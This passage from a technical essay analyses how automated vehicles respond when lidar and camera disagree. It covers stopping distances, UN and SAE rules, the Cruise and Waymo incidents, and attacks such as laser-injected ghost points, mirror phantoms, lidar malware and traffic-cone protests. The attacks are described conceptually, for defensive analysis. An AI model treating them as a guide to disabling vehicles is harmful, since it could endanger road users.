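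The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, sued over the rule in January 2025, and the case is still pending. Its head, John Bozzella, said that without substantial changes the rule would make cars brake unpredictably and erratically, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. His members would have to pay for compliance, but the arithmetic of the two voting rules supports part of his complaint, since reducing misses with the same sensors increases false braking. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year, and it has invited evidence on the risks of unexpected braking, as SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* reports.

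The proposal would also set procedures for verifying that a braking system can detect a malfunction and alert the driver, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*. A lasting conflict between radar and camera could be one sign of a malfunction. Such an alert relies on a driver who can take over, which a driverless vehicle does not have.

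## How vehicles respond to a detected inconsistency

The UN regulation on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, makes the driver responsible at all times. A driver who gets a warning about the braking system can still look at the road. But an automated driving system can let the driver disengage only because it handles every situation reasonably expected in its operating conditions by itself, so it needs its own response when its sensors conflict.

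### One alarm at motorway speed

Suppose an automated vehicle is travelling at 108 kilometres per hour (30 metres per second), with another car 30 metres behind. Its lidar reports a stationary car in the lane 150 metres ahead, its camera shows an empty lane, and a consistency check raises an alarm. Whether or not someone is deceiving a sensor, the lane may be empty or blocked:

| | The lane is empty | The car is there |
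|---|---|---|
| False alarm | The lidar has picked up a reflection | Low sun has washed out the camera image |
| True alarm | Someone has injected a ghost with a laser | A printed patch hides the car from the camera's network |

Whether the vehicle should brake depends on the column, but the alarm is evidence about the row at most. Waiting for better evidence makes the braking harder. If the vehicle waits for $t$ seconds at speed $v$ and the obstacle was first reported at distance $D$, it has to decelerate at

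$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(D - vt)}.$$

| Delay | Distance left | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 150 m | 3.0 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 135 m | 3.3 m/s² |
| 1 s | 120 m | 3.8 m/s² |
| 2 s | 90 m | 5.0 m/s² |
| 3 s | 60 m | 7.5 m/s² |

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads, defines a collision risk as imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent the collision. The vehicle in this scene reaches that point after two seconds.

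### Ignoring the alarm or distrusting a sensor

If the vehicle ignores the alarm, its response depends on its fusion rule. Under the both-agree rule, it keeps driving and, if there is a car ahead, hits it at full speed. Under the either-one rule, it brakes even if the lane is empty. The alarm doesn't change how the vehicle drives, whether it is true or false, although a stored record of it could still help investigators later.

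When the lidar detects a car ahead and the camera does not, the vehicle cannot tell from the disagreement alone which sensor to distrust. If it ignores the lidar, it correctly drives on when the detection is a reflection or a laser ghost, but it hits the car when the car is real. If it ignores the camera, it brakes for every false detection. A radar that discounts stationary objects would be a poor tiebreaker when the car is stopped.

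Switching the lidar off for the rest of the journey after a false alarm also deprives the vehicle of a working sensor for hours. After a true alarm, it removes the attacker's false points, but the check then has no lidar data to compare with the camera data, so a later attack on the camera could go unnoticed.

Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a related design that replaces software instead of a sensor. When a detector flags the primary module, a verified fallback module takes over. They tested their detection methods on the QCar, a small research vehicle, by blinding its depth camera and tampering with its perception software. A verified fallback is a good defense against tampered software, but it helps less against false lidar points injected with a laser, because a fallback that reads the same lidar receives the same points.

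### Braking for every reported obstacle

The vehicle can also treat every obstacle that any sensor reports as real. In the motorway scene, it would wait half a second for five scans, then brake at 3.3 metres per second squared and stop in time if the car is real. If the lane is empty, the main risk is being hit from behind. A following driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds can avoid a collision by braking at about 3.8 metres per second squared. One who looks away for three seconds needs about 6.7, close to an emergency stop.

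If the ghost lidar reflection disappears after a few scans, the vehicle can release the brakes with little harm done, but an attacker can keep the reflection in place until the vehicle stops.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives this strategy a firmer basis. The name comes from an older design for control software, in which a simple controller that engineers can verify takes over when a complex one endangers the system. Here the complex part is the usual neural-network detector, and the simple part is a classical lidar algorithm that groups neighbouring points into obstacles by their geometry, without identifying the objects. Because the algorithm is a fixed calculation, Bansal and colleagues could derive limits on what it detects. If it finds an obstacle that the networks have missed and the vehicle is on course to hit it, the system triggers a corrective action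 such as braking.

In tests with the driving software running in a simulated world, the design reportedly gave predictable protection against missed obstacles within the derived limits. Those limits depend on the lidar. For example, if the algorithm needs two beams on an object and the beams are 0.4 degrees apart vertically, neighbouring beams are 75 centimetres apart at 107 metres. A car 1.5 metres high is therefore certain to receive two beams only up to that distance. If the vehicle reacts after half a second, stopping from 108 kilometres per hour takes 128 metres when it brakes at 4 metres per second squared and 79 metres when it brakes at 7. In this example, the guarantee covers the motorway scene only if the vehicle brakes hard.

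The design is suited to attacks that deceive a neural network without changing the lidar data much, such as the printed patch on the parked car. It could also detect Cao and colleagues' altered traffic cone. But the simple algorithm relies on the lidar data, so it would brake for a dense laser ghost and miss a car whose points a removal attack had erased.

### Slowing down

Gentle braking gives the vehicle more time to collect evidence. If the vehicle slows at 2 metres per second squared for two seconds after the first five scans, it has 79 metres left and is travelling at 26 metres per second. A stop then requires 4.3 metres per second squared. If it had held its speed instead, the stop would require 6. If the lane turns out to be empty, the vehicle has lost 14 kilometres per hour and can speed up again. An attacker who keeps the ghost consistent can still make the vehicle slow for two seconds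 and then stop, unless the vehicle finds better evidence in the meantime.

Regulation 157 already links speed to sensing. It defines the maximum operational speed as the speed the system selects under current environmental and sensor conditions, and the sensing system's capability has to determine it. A vehicle that no longer trusts its lidar could apply the same principle by choosing a speed from which it can stop within the range $R$ of its remaining sensors:

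$$R = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $t_r$ is the reaction time. If the camera alone detects stopped cars reliably up to 60 metres (an invented figure), a vehicle that reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared can travel at 72 kilometres per hour. This is a reasonable response to a conflict that lasts, because it costs some travel time if the alarm is false and keeps the vehicle able to stop if it is true. However, a car travelling at 72 among others at 120 creates a risk of its own.

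### Asking a driver

SAE International's engineering standard J3016 distinguishes levels of automation partly by who responds when a failure affects driving or when conditions are no longer those the system was designed for. The standard calls this response the fallback. At level 3, a person in the vehicle must be ready to take over on request. At level 4, the system performs the fallback itself and brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which the standard defines as stable and stopped.

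Regulation 157 describes a system of the first kind, which issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take control, and performs a minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver does not respond. It normally has to wait at least ten seconds before starting the manoeuvre. In the motorway scene the vehicle covers 300 metres in ten seconds, twice the distance to the reported car, so the driver cannot resolve this conflict. The system has to keep driving and avoid collisions during the request.

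Handing control to the driver is more useful when the sensors conflict for minutes. If the cause is a bent camera mounting rather than an attack, the driver can take over and have the car repaired. The driver can also take over during a real attack, since a laser aimed at the lidar does not alter the view through the windscreen. However, frequent false alarms would defeat the purpose of automation and could teach drivers to ignore requests to take over.

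GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises an October proposal for the newer UN regulation on automated driving. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want a vehicle to go directly to its fallback when there is too little time to hand over control.

### Stopping

Under Regulation 157, the minimum risk manoeuvre should aim for a deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared. The system may exceed this briefly, for instance to get the driver's attention, or after a severe failure. Braking at the limit, the vehicle in the motorway scene stops in 113 metres. If it starts braking after half a second, it stops 22 metres short of the reported car, so this response is safe when the car is real.

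If the lane is empty, stopping makes the vehicle a stationary obstacle on a motorway. It could move to the hard shoulder instead, and above 60 kilometres per hour the regulation permits only systems that can change lanes during the manoeuvre. But the lane change normally can't begin in the first three seconds, by which time the vehicle has slowed to 18 metres per second and covered 72 of the 113 metres it takes to stop. It also needs sensors to find a gap, and after the alarm those sensors may be unreliable. Stopping for a false alarm therefore creates a hazard, and even when the attack is real, stopping may be what the attacker wants.

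### What the rules require

Regulation 157 has been in force since January 2021, and the treaty record of the United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties. It requires the system to check itself continuously for failures and to confirm its detection range. A single sensor failure counts as a system failure and prompts the system to ask the driver to take over. The sensor failure counts as severe, which allows an immediate stop, only if something else also affects safe operation.

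A lidar that receives an attacker's pulses has not failed in the ordinary sense, because it correctly measures the light that reaches it. The regulation's closest requirement to this case is that a single perception malfunction without a failure must not lead to a hazardous event. Manufacturers can choose how to meet this requirement.

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) covers vehicle cyber security and comes from UNECE, the UN body that hosts negotiations on vehicle rules. Manufacturers must implement measures that detect and prevent cyber-attacks, keep data for analysing attempted attacks, and report their monitoring results at least once a year. The regulation doesn't prescribe how a moving vehicle should behave once it has detected an attack. Its list of threats includes false satellite-navigation messages and "interference with short range wireless systems or sensors", which plausibly covers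 a laser aimed at a lidar. Approval authorities test samples of the measures, concentrating on risks that the manufacturer has rated high.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but its abilities fall short, as when low sun blinds a healthy camera. Developers who follow it search for such situations and reduce their risk. ISO 26262 covers component faults, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks. Any of these problems could trigger a consistency alarm. Engineers usually handle them in separate processes, but the vehicle needs one response before anyone knows the cause.

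None of these rules requires a particular response when working sensors conflict. Manufacturers still have an indirect duty, because Regulation 157 requires the system to manage all situations without unreasonable risk. A manufacturer could argue that its vehicles comply whether they discard the lidar data or brake.

### The new UN regulation on automated driving

The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted a broader regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) expected it to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives a later date. The treaty's parties have six months to object to the text, numbered 185. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, it counts as adopted under the treaty and enters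 into force that day, which would be about 30 January 2027 at the earliest. A UN official also gave AFP January 2027 as the month, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The forum adopted identical rules under a second treaty with partly different members.

The European Union has had separate approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

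Regulation 185 requires a system to drive at least as well as a competent human. It uses the term "mitigated risk condition" where older texts use "minimal risk condition". One of its requirements concerns "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities", and negotiators have discussed what these words cover. A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* defines them together as any failure in the system's ability to drive within its intended conditions, including faults within the system itself. The proposal is guidance and does not mention conflicts between sensors, but under that interpretation a conflict would count if it left the vehicle unable to tell whether its lane was clear, while a brief mismatch over a parked van would not.

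### When driverless vehicles stop

A driverless vehicle can ask a remote operator for help. A British paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person supplies information while the system keeps driving, from remote driving, in which the person drives. In the motorway scene, an assistant would be too slow to prevent a collision but could help once the vehicle has slowed or stopped. If the detected object is a ghost, the assistant would see an empty lane in the camera image and clear the vehicle to continue. A patch that deceives the camera's network would rarely deceive a person looking at the same image, but a replayed image would deceive both.

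A crash in San Francisco shows how a cautious response can go wrong even without an attack. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responds after a crash. Pulling over is normally safer than stopping in a lane, but here it caused further harm because the software had misunderstood its surroundings. A vehicle responding to a consistency alarm may also have misunderstood its surroundings, so pulling over could be dangerous then too.

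The second event was a power cut on 20 December 2025 that left many of the city's traffic signals dark. Waymo's driverless cars stalled at junctions and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service until the next day. Waymo said in a company post that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they had passed more than 7,000 of them that day. Sometimes, though, a car asks a remote assistant to confirm what to do. These requests spiked during the power cut, and some cars waited too long for an answer. Waymo said it would give its software information about power cuts so that the cars could act more decisively. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the ride service, said it was looking into the incident.

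The sensors in those cars were working, and the requests were a precaution from the early days of the service. Each request was reasonable for a single car, but many cars asked at once, and average request rates don't show such spikes. In an invented example, 1,000 vehicles each raise 0.3 consistency alarms an hour, the rate calculated earlier for independent errors, and an assistant takes 30 seconds to handle each alarm. Two or three assistants would be busy on average. If low sun then causes 300 of the vehicles to ask for help at the same moment, ten assistants need 15 minutes to answer them all, and the last vehicle blocks its lane for that whole time. If each vehicle instead raised 800 alarms an hour, as in the model with lasting errors, the fleet would need about 6,700 assistants even without a spike.

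Regulators have not settled how to treat such stops. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a paper on the reporting rules in Regulation 185, points out that a manufacturer must report a vehicle that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to. The rules do not require a report if the vehicle reaches one in an unsafe place, a term the regulation does not define. A vehicle stranded in a junction could therefore count as a successful fallback. Britain has suggested that new requirements could cover how a system behaves when expected remote support does not arrive. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, with remote assistance among the proposed topics, and is accepting comments until 31 July 2027.

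## Triggering the alarm on purpose to stop the vehicle

If a vehicle stops whenever its sensors conflict, an attacker can stop it more easily. Without a consistency check, someone who wants to block traffic needs a ghost that the software accepts as a car. With the check, an unconvincing ghost also works, because the vehicle stops whether it accepts the ghost as a car or flags it. The check helps against this denial-of-service attack only if the vehicle responds differently to a flagged ghost than to a real car.

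### Passing a check and setting it off

False data must meet every condition a check tests in order to pass, but breaking one condition sets the check off.

| Check | To pass it, the attacker needs | To set it off, the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar geometry | Enough points for a solid object, and an empty space behind it | One point in a real car's shadow, for Shadow-Catcher's first stage |
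| Camera–lidar agreement | Matching false data in both sensors, or a real object to line up with | An object that only one sensor reports |
| Motion over time | Several seconds of plausible movement | A cluster that suddenly appears in an open lane |

An attacker who only wants to trigger the alarm does not have to imitate a real object convincingly. A pedestrian 5 to 10 metres ahead returns 455 lidar points on average in KITTI, according to Hau and colleagues, so an attacker limited to 200 points cannot copy one, but fewer points may be enough to cause an alarm. Poor control over the laser also matters less. Sato and colleagues measured 35-centimetre jumps between scans, which make a ghost less convincing but could trigger a check on motion. The attacker also does not have to synchronise two devices to within 50 milliseconds. They still need equipment that reaches the sensor, and a check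 that examines only detected objects will not raise an alarm until the false points produce a detection.

Attacks on in-vehicle networks show the same difference in effort. The attack in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (2026) records normal traffic, learns how the measurements relate to one another and keeps its false data within the usual range. It pushed a car out of its lane while each monitor's alarm rate stayed within 1.4 percentage points of normal. Cruder attacks, such as flooding the network or replaying old messages, needed less "attack potential" (the measure of effort in ISO/SAE 21434), but at least one monitor reported each of them. The crude attacks are therefore the better choice for someone who wants to trigger an alarm. The paper also proposes adjusting risk scores for how well monitors detect an attack, but lowering the score of a detected attack would be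 a mistake if the vehicle stops on detection.

None of the following cases involved a consistency alarm. They show only that people can halt a cautious vehicle, and how.

### Harmless objects that stop a planner

*Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a search for harmless scenes that make the planner, the software that decides whether to drive on, stop or change lane, needlessly stop the car or abandon a manoeuvre. The search program, PlanFuzz, starts from rules based on ordinary driving, such as that a car following its lane should not stop for stationary objects entirely off the road. PlanFuzz generates objects at random, moves any that break the rule to the nearest permitted position, and runs the planner. It measures how close the planner's calculations came to a stop decision, then alters the most promising scenes and tries again.

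PlanFuzz found nine flaws in three planners from Apollo and Autoware, in 46 seconds each on average. Seven can stop the vehicle permanently, one can keep it from reaching its destination by other means, and one can cause an emergency stop. The first kind includes a flaw in Apollo 5.0, which kept a margin of 0.4 metres from every stationary object. If a box stands just outside each edge of a lane 2.7 metres wide, the planner calculates the usable width as

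$$2.7 - 2 \times 0.4 = 1.9 \text{ metres}.$$

It assumes that the vehicle is 2.11 metres wide, so it treats the empty lane as blocked.

Autoware used a margin of 1.2 metres. In a simulation, it stopped about 10 metres before two roadside boxes and was still there half an hour later. Wan and colleagues also drove a real car past a cardboard box and a bin in a car park, then ran Autoware on the recorded lidar data. The planner output a stop decision in every frame. This confirms the flaw on real sensor data, though the software was not driving the car.

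The sensors detected the boxes correctly, so a consistency check would have had nothing to flag. Wan and colleagues attribute eight of the nine flaws to overcautious settings or logic and one to a likely programming error. Smaller margins would make it harder for an attacker to stop the vehicle but might make the vehicle less safe, and raising a consistency check's alarm threshold involves the same tradeoff. Wan and colleagues left attacks that falsify the planner's sensor data to later work.

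### Sensor loss and mirrors

Hallyburton and Pajic (2026), in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, tested a tactical autonomous vehicle that runs production software. They had installed malware in its lidar with the lidar maker's help. A real attacker would need earlier access to the sensor to do this. When they activated the malware remotely, the lidar stopped sending data. The missing data alone triggered an emergency stop, and the camera's view of a clear road played no part.

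In another run, the malware erased a traffic barrel from the lidar data, and the vehicle drove into the barrel although its camera was working normally. The vehicle therefore reacted when the lidar sent no data, but not when the data was false. Hallyburton and Pajic demonstrated each effect only once. Sato and colleagues blinded the lidar with a laser flood, which needs no malware, but their test vehicle did not detect this and kept driving.

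*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes tests in which mirrors also stopped a real vehicle in fully autonomous mode. The vehicle stopped because its software took the reflections for real obstacles, not because of an alarm. A camera–lidar check might have flagged some of these phantom obstacles, but a vehicle that stops whenever the check flags an object would have stopped anyway.

*MirrorGuard* (2026) examined what happens to the traffic behind. In its closed-loop tests, where the vehicle's decisions change what happens next, the planner stopped the vehicle in every run with a mirror attack, and the following car, modelled with a reaction time of 1.75 seconds, hit it from behind every time. The paper's defence removed over 98% of the false points and no phantom track formed, so the vehicle drove on and the following car never came closer than its normal gap of 2 metres.

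### Traffic cones in San Francisco

The strongest evidence that people would stop driverless vehicles on purpose comes from a protest against the expansion of robotaxi services. In July 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel posted a video showing that a traffic cone on the bonnet disables a Waymo or Cruise car. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) describes the campaign. A Mission Local reporter accompanied four members on bicycles one Saturday night and saw them target three cars. According to Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023), a car stays frozen until someone removes the cone, and the group caused dozens of such incidents over a few months.

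It is uncertain why traffic cones disable the cars. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* reports that neither company answered questions about it. Futurism repeats a claim from Motherboard that the cones block the lidar on the roof. The software may instead have treated the cone as an obstacle directly ahead, in which case stopping was the correct response. A conflict between sensors would also fit what people saw, but there is no public evidence of a consistency alarm.

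Pajic had doubted that anyone would set up lasers to attack ordinary cars, but the protests show that some people have a motive to stop robotaxis. The activists used a method that cost almost nothing, and a consistency alarm would give people like them another method only if triggering it were as easy as placing a cone.

### Whether to stop or drive on

The harm from stopping on every alarm depends on how many alarms there are, and the harm from ignoring them depends on how many conceal a real obstacle. Over a million hours of driving, let $f$ be the number of alarms that honest sensors raise over an empty lane and $a$ the number that attackers trigger over an empty lane. Let $r$ be the number of alarms with a real obstacle ahead that the vehicle would otherwise fail to avoid. If a stop leads to a severe collision with probability $s$, and driving on towards a real obstacle does so with probability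 $h$, the expected numbers of severe collisions are

$$H_{\text{stop}} = (f + a + r)\,s \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_{\text{continue}} = r\,h.$$

Suppose an alarm has a real obstacle behind it once in 10,000 hours, so $r = 100$. Let $s$ be 1 in 1,000 and $h$ be 1 in 2. All these numbers are invented. The first row of the table uses the 0.3 false alarms an hour from the earlier calculation, which assumed independent errors.

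| False alarms per hour | Deliberate alarms per hour | Severe collisions if the vehicle stops | Severe collisions if it drives on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | none | 300 | 50 |
| 0.01 | none | 10 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 20 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 110 | 50 |

Stopping is better when there are fewer than $rh/s = 50{,}000$ alarms in a million hours, or one in 20 hours. With 0.01 false alarms an hour, attackers would have to trigger about one alarm per vehicle every 25 hours to make stopping the worse policy. That is unlikely across a whole fleet, but easy on a single street where someone targets every passing vehicle. The calculation also leaves out delays and blocked roads, which make stopping less attractive. Neither policy meets Oboril and colleagues' lower target of at most one collision per million hours in any row of the table.

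Attackers would also adapt to the policy. Stopping on every alarm makes it worthwhile to trigger alarms, which raises $a$, while ignoring alarms makes it more attractive to hide a real obstacle, which raises $r$. If $r$ doubled to 200, the collisions caused by driving on would double from 50 to 100.

The safety of driving on also depends on what the vehicle can still sense. In *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact*, Bello, Comert and colleagues (2026) simulated automated vehicles that receive traffic light timings by radio. An attacker parked at a junction blocks these messages with a flood of junk data. The vehicles then either stop before the junction or keep driving on their own sensors, which cannot see the red light in this model. Compared with the same policy without an attack, the flood increased red-light running by 68% among vehicles that kept driving and by 12% among those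 that stopped, though the 12% increase was not statistically significant. Hard braking rose by 18% when vehicles stopped, a borderline result, and by 16% when they drove on, which was not significant. Vehicles that could read the light with a camera should do better when they drive on.

The trigger was a missing message, not a conflict between sensors. In the simulation, congestion on the radio channel cut the share of messages delivered from 61% to 26% as automated vehicles rose from 10% to 90% of traffic, even without an attack. The flood made less difference as congestion grew, because many vehicles were already losing the signal.

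### Slowing down before stopping

A vehicle can respond to an alarm in steps. Shahriar and colleagues, who delayed lidar data to make Autoware brake for a vehicle that had already passed, suggest slowing down, leaving a larger gap or lowering the level of automation when confidence in the sensors is low. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* reports simulated motorway runs in which the car ahead disappeared from perception. Slowing down when perception became unstable cut the share of runs with a collision from 27.3% to 9.4% and increased travel time by 6.8%.

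In the cost model, suppose slowing down causes a severe collision after one alarm in 100,000 and prevents 80% of the collisions with real obstacles. The total then falls to about 11, as the last row of the table shows, compared with 110 for stopping and 50 for driving on. But an attacker can still hold the vehicle at low speed for as long as they keep triggering alarms.

### Waiting for the alarm to persist

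The same simulations tested a rule requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before the vehicle makes an emergency stop. Without the rule, phantom obstacles triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of motorway runs, and 72.6% of those phantoms lasted less than 0.3 seconds. The rule reduced false emergency braking by 63.7%.

An attacker can defeat a multi-frame rule by sustaining the deception for longer, as Sato and colleagues did with a false wall. Requiring more frames makes that harder but delays the response to real obstacles. The rule therefore protects well against brief faults but much less well against an attacker with steady equipment.

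### Asking a third sensor

If the lidar detects a car that the camera does not, radar can break the tie. If the vehicle keeps driving when two of the three sensors show a clear lane, an attacker must produce false readings in two sensors to stop it. This removes much of the advantage of causing a contradiction.

A third sensor does not always settle a disagreement between the other two. A radar that discounts stationary objects is a poor tiebreaker when the other sensors disagree about one, and an attacker who falsifies two sensors in the same way can still outvote the third. If the attacker blinds one of the three, the remaining two cannot settle a conflict by majority vote.

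### Limiting repeated stops

A vehicle could also limit how often it stops without finding an obstacle. If it ignored alarms after three such stops, an attacker could trigger three false alarms and then hide a real car. It would be safer for the vehicle to proceed at walking or cycling speed after the third stop. At 10 kilometres per hour, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 4 metres per second squared, it can stop in 2.4 metres, so it can rely on short-range sensors. This works on a city street but not on a motorway.

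Such limits are hard to design. Apollo's planner had timeouts meant to stop it from waiting forever at a four-way stop sign, but Wan and colleagues found that two parked bicycles could defeat them. A remote operator could decide when to proceed, but operators also make mistakes. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo car that got stuck at traffic cones even though they were not blocking its road. It requested remote help twice, which made things worse, and a road crew eventually had to come. A deliberate campaign could also produce a surge in requests like the one that stalled Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut.

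### Comparing alarms across a fleet

One vehicle cannot easily tell a deliberately triggered alarm from a false one, but a fleet operator can look for clusters of alarms at the same place. Suppose 200 vehicles pass a junction each day, each spends 10 seconds there, and sensors that are not under attack raise 0.01 false alarms per vehicle per hour. The junction would then average about 0.0056 false alarms a day. In a city with 10,000 such junctions, two false alarms at the same junction on the same day would happen by chance about once a week, and three about once in ten years. Three alarms at one junction in a day would be a strong reason to investigate.

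Alarms also cluster without an attacker, for instance where a glass building reflects laser pulses or low sun shines along a street, so a cluster alone does not show whether an attacker is there. An attacker on a bicycle can also move on before a cluster forms. If the fleet avoids the street, an attacker can close it to every vehicle in the fleet with a few false alarms. If the company tells its vehicles to ignore alarms there, it creates the same weakness as Tesla's whitelist of bridges and signs, and an attacker could hide a real obstacle in that spot. Sending a person to look avoids both problems but takes time.
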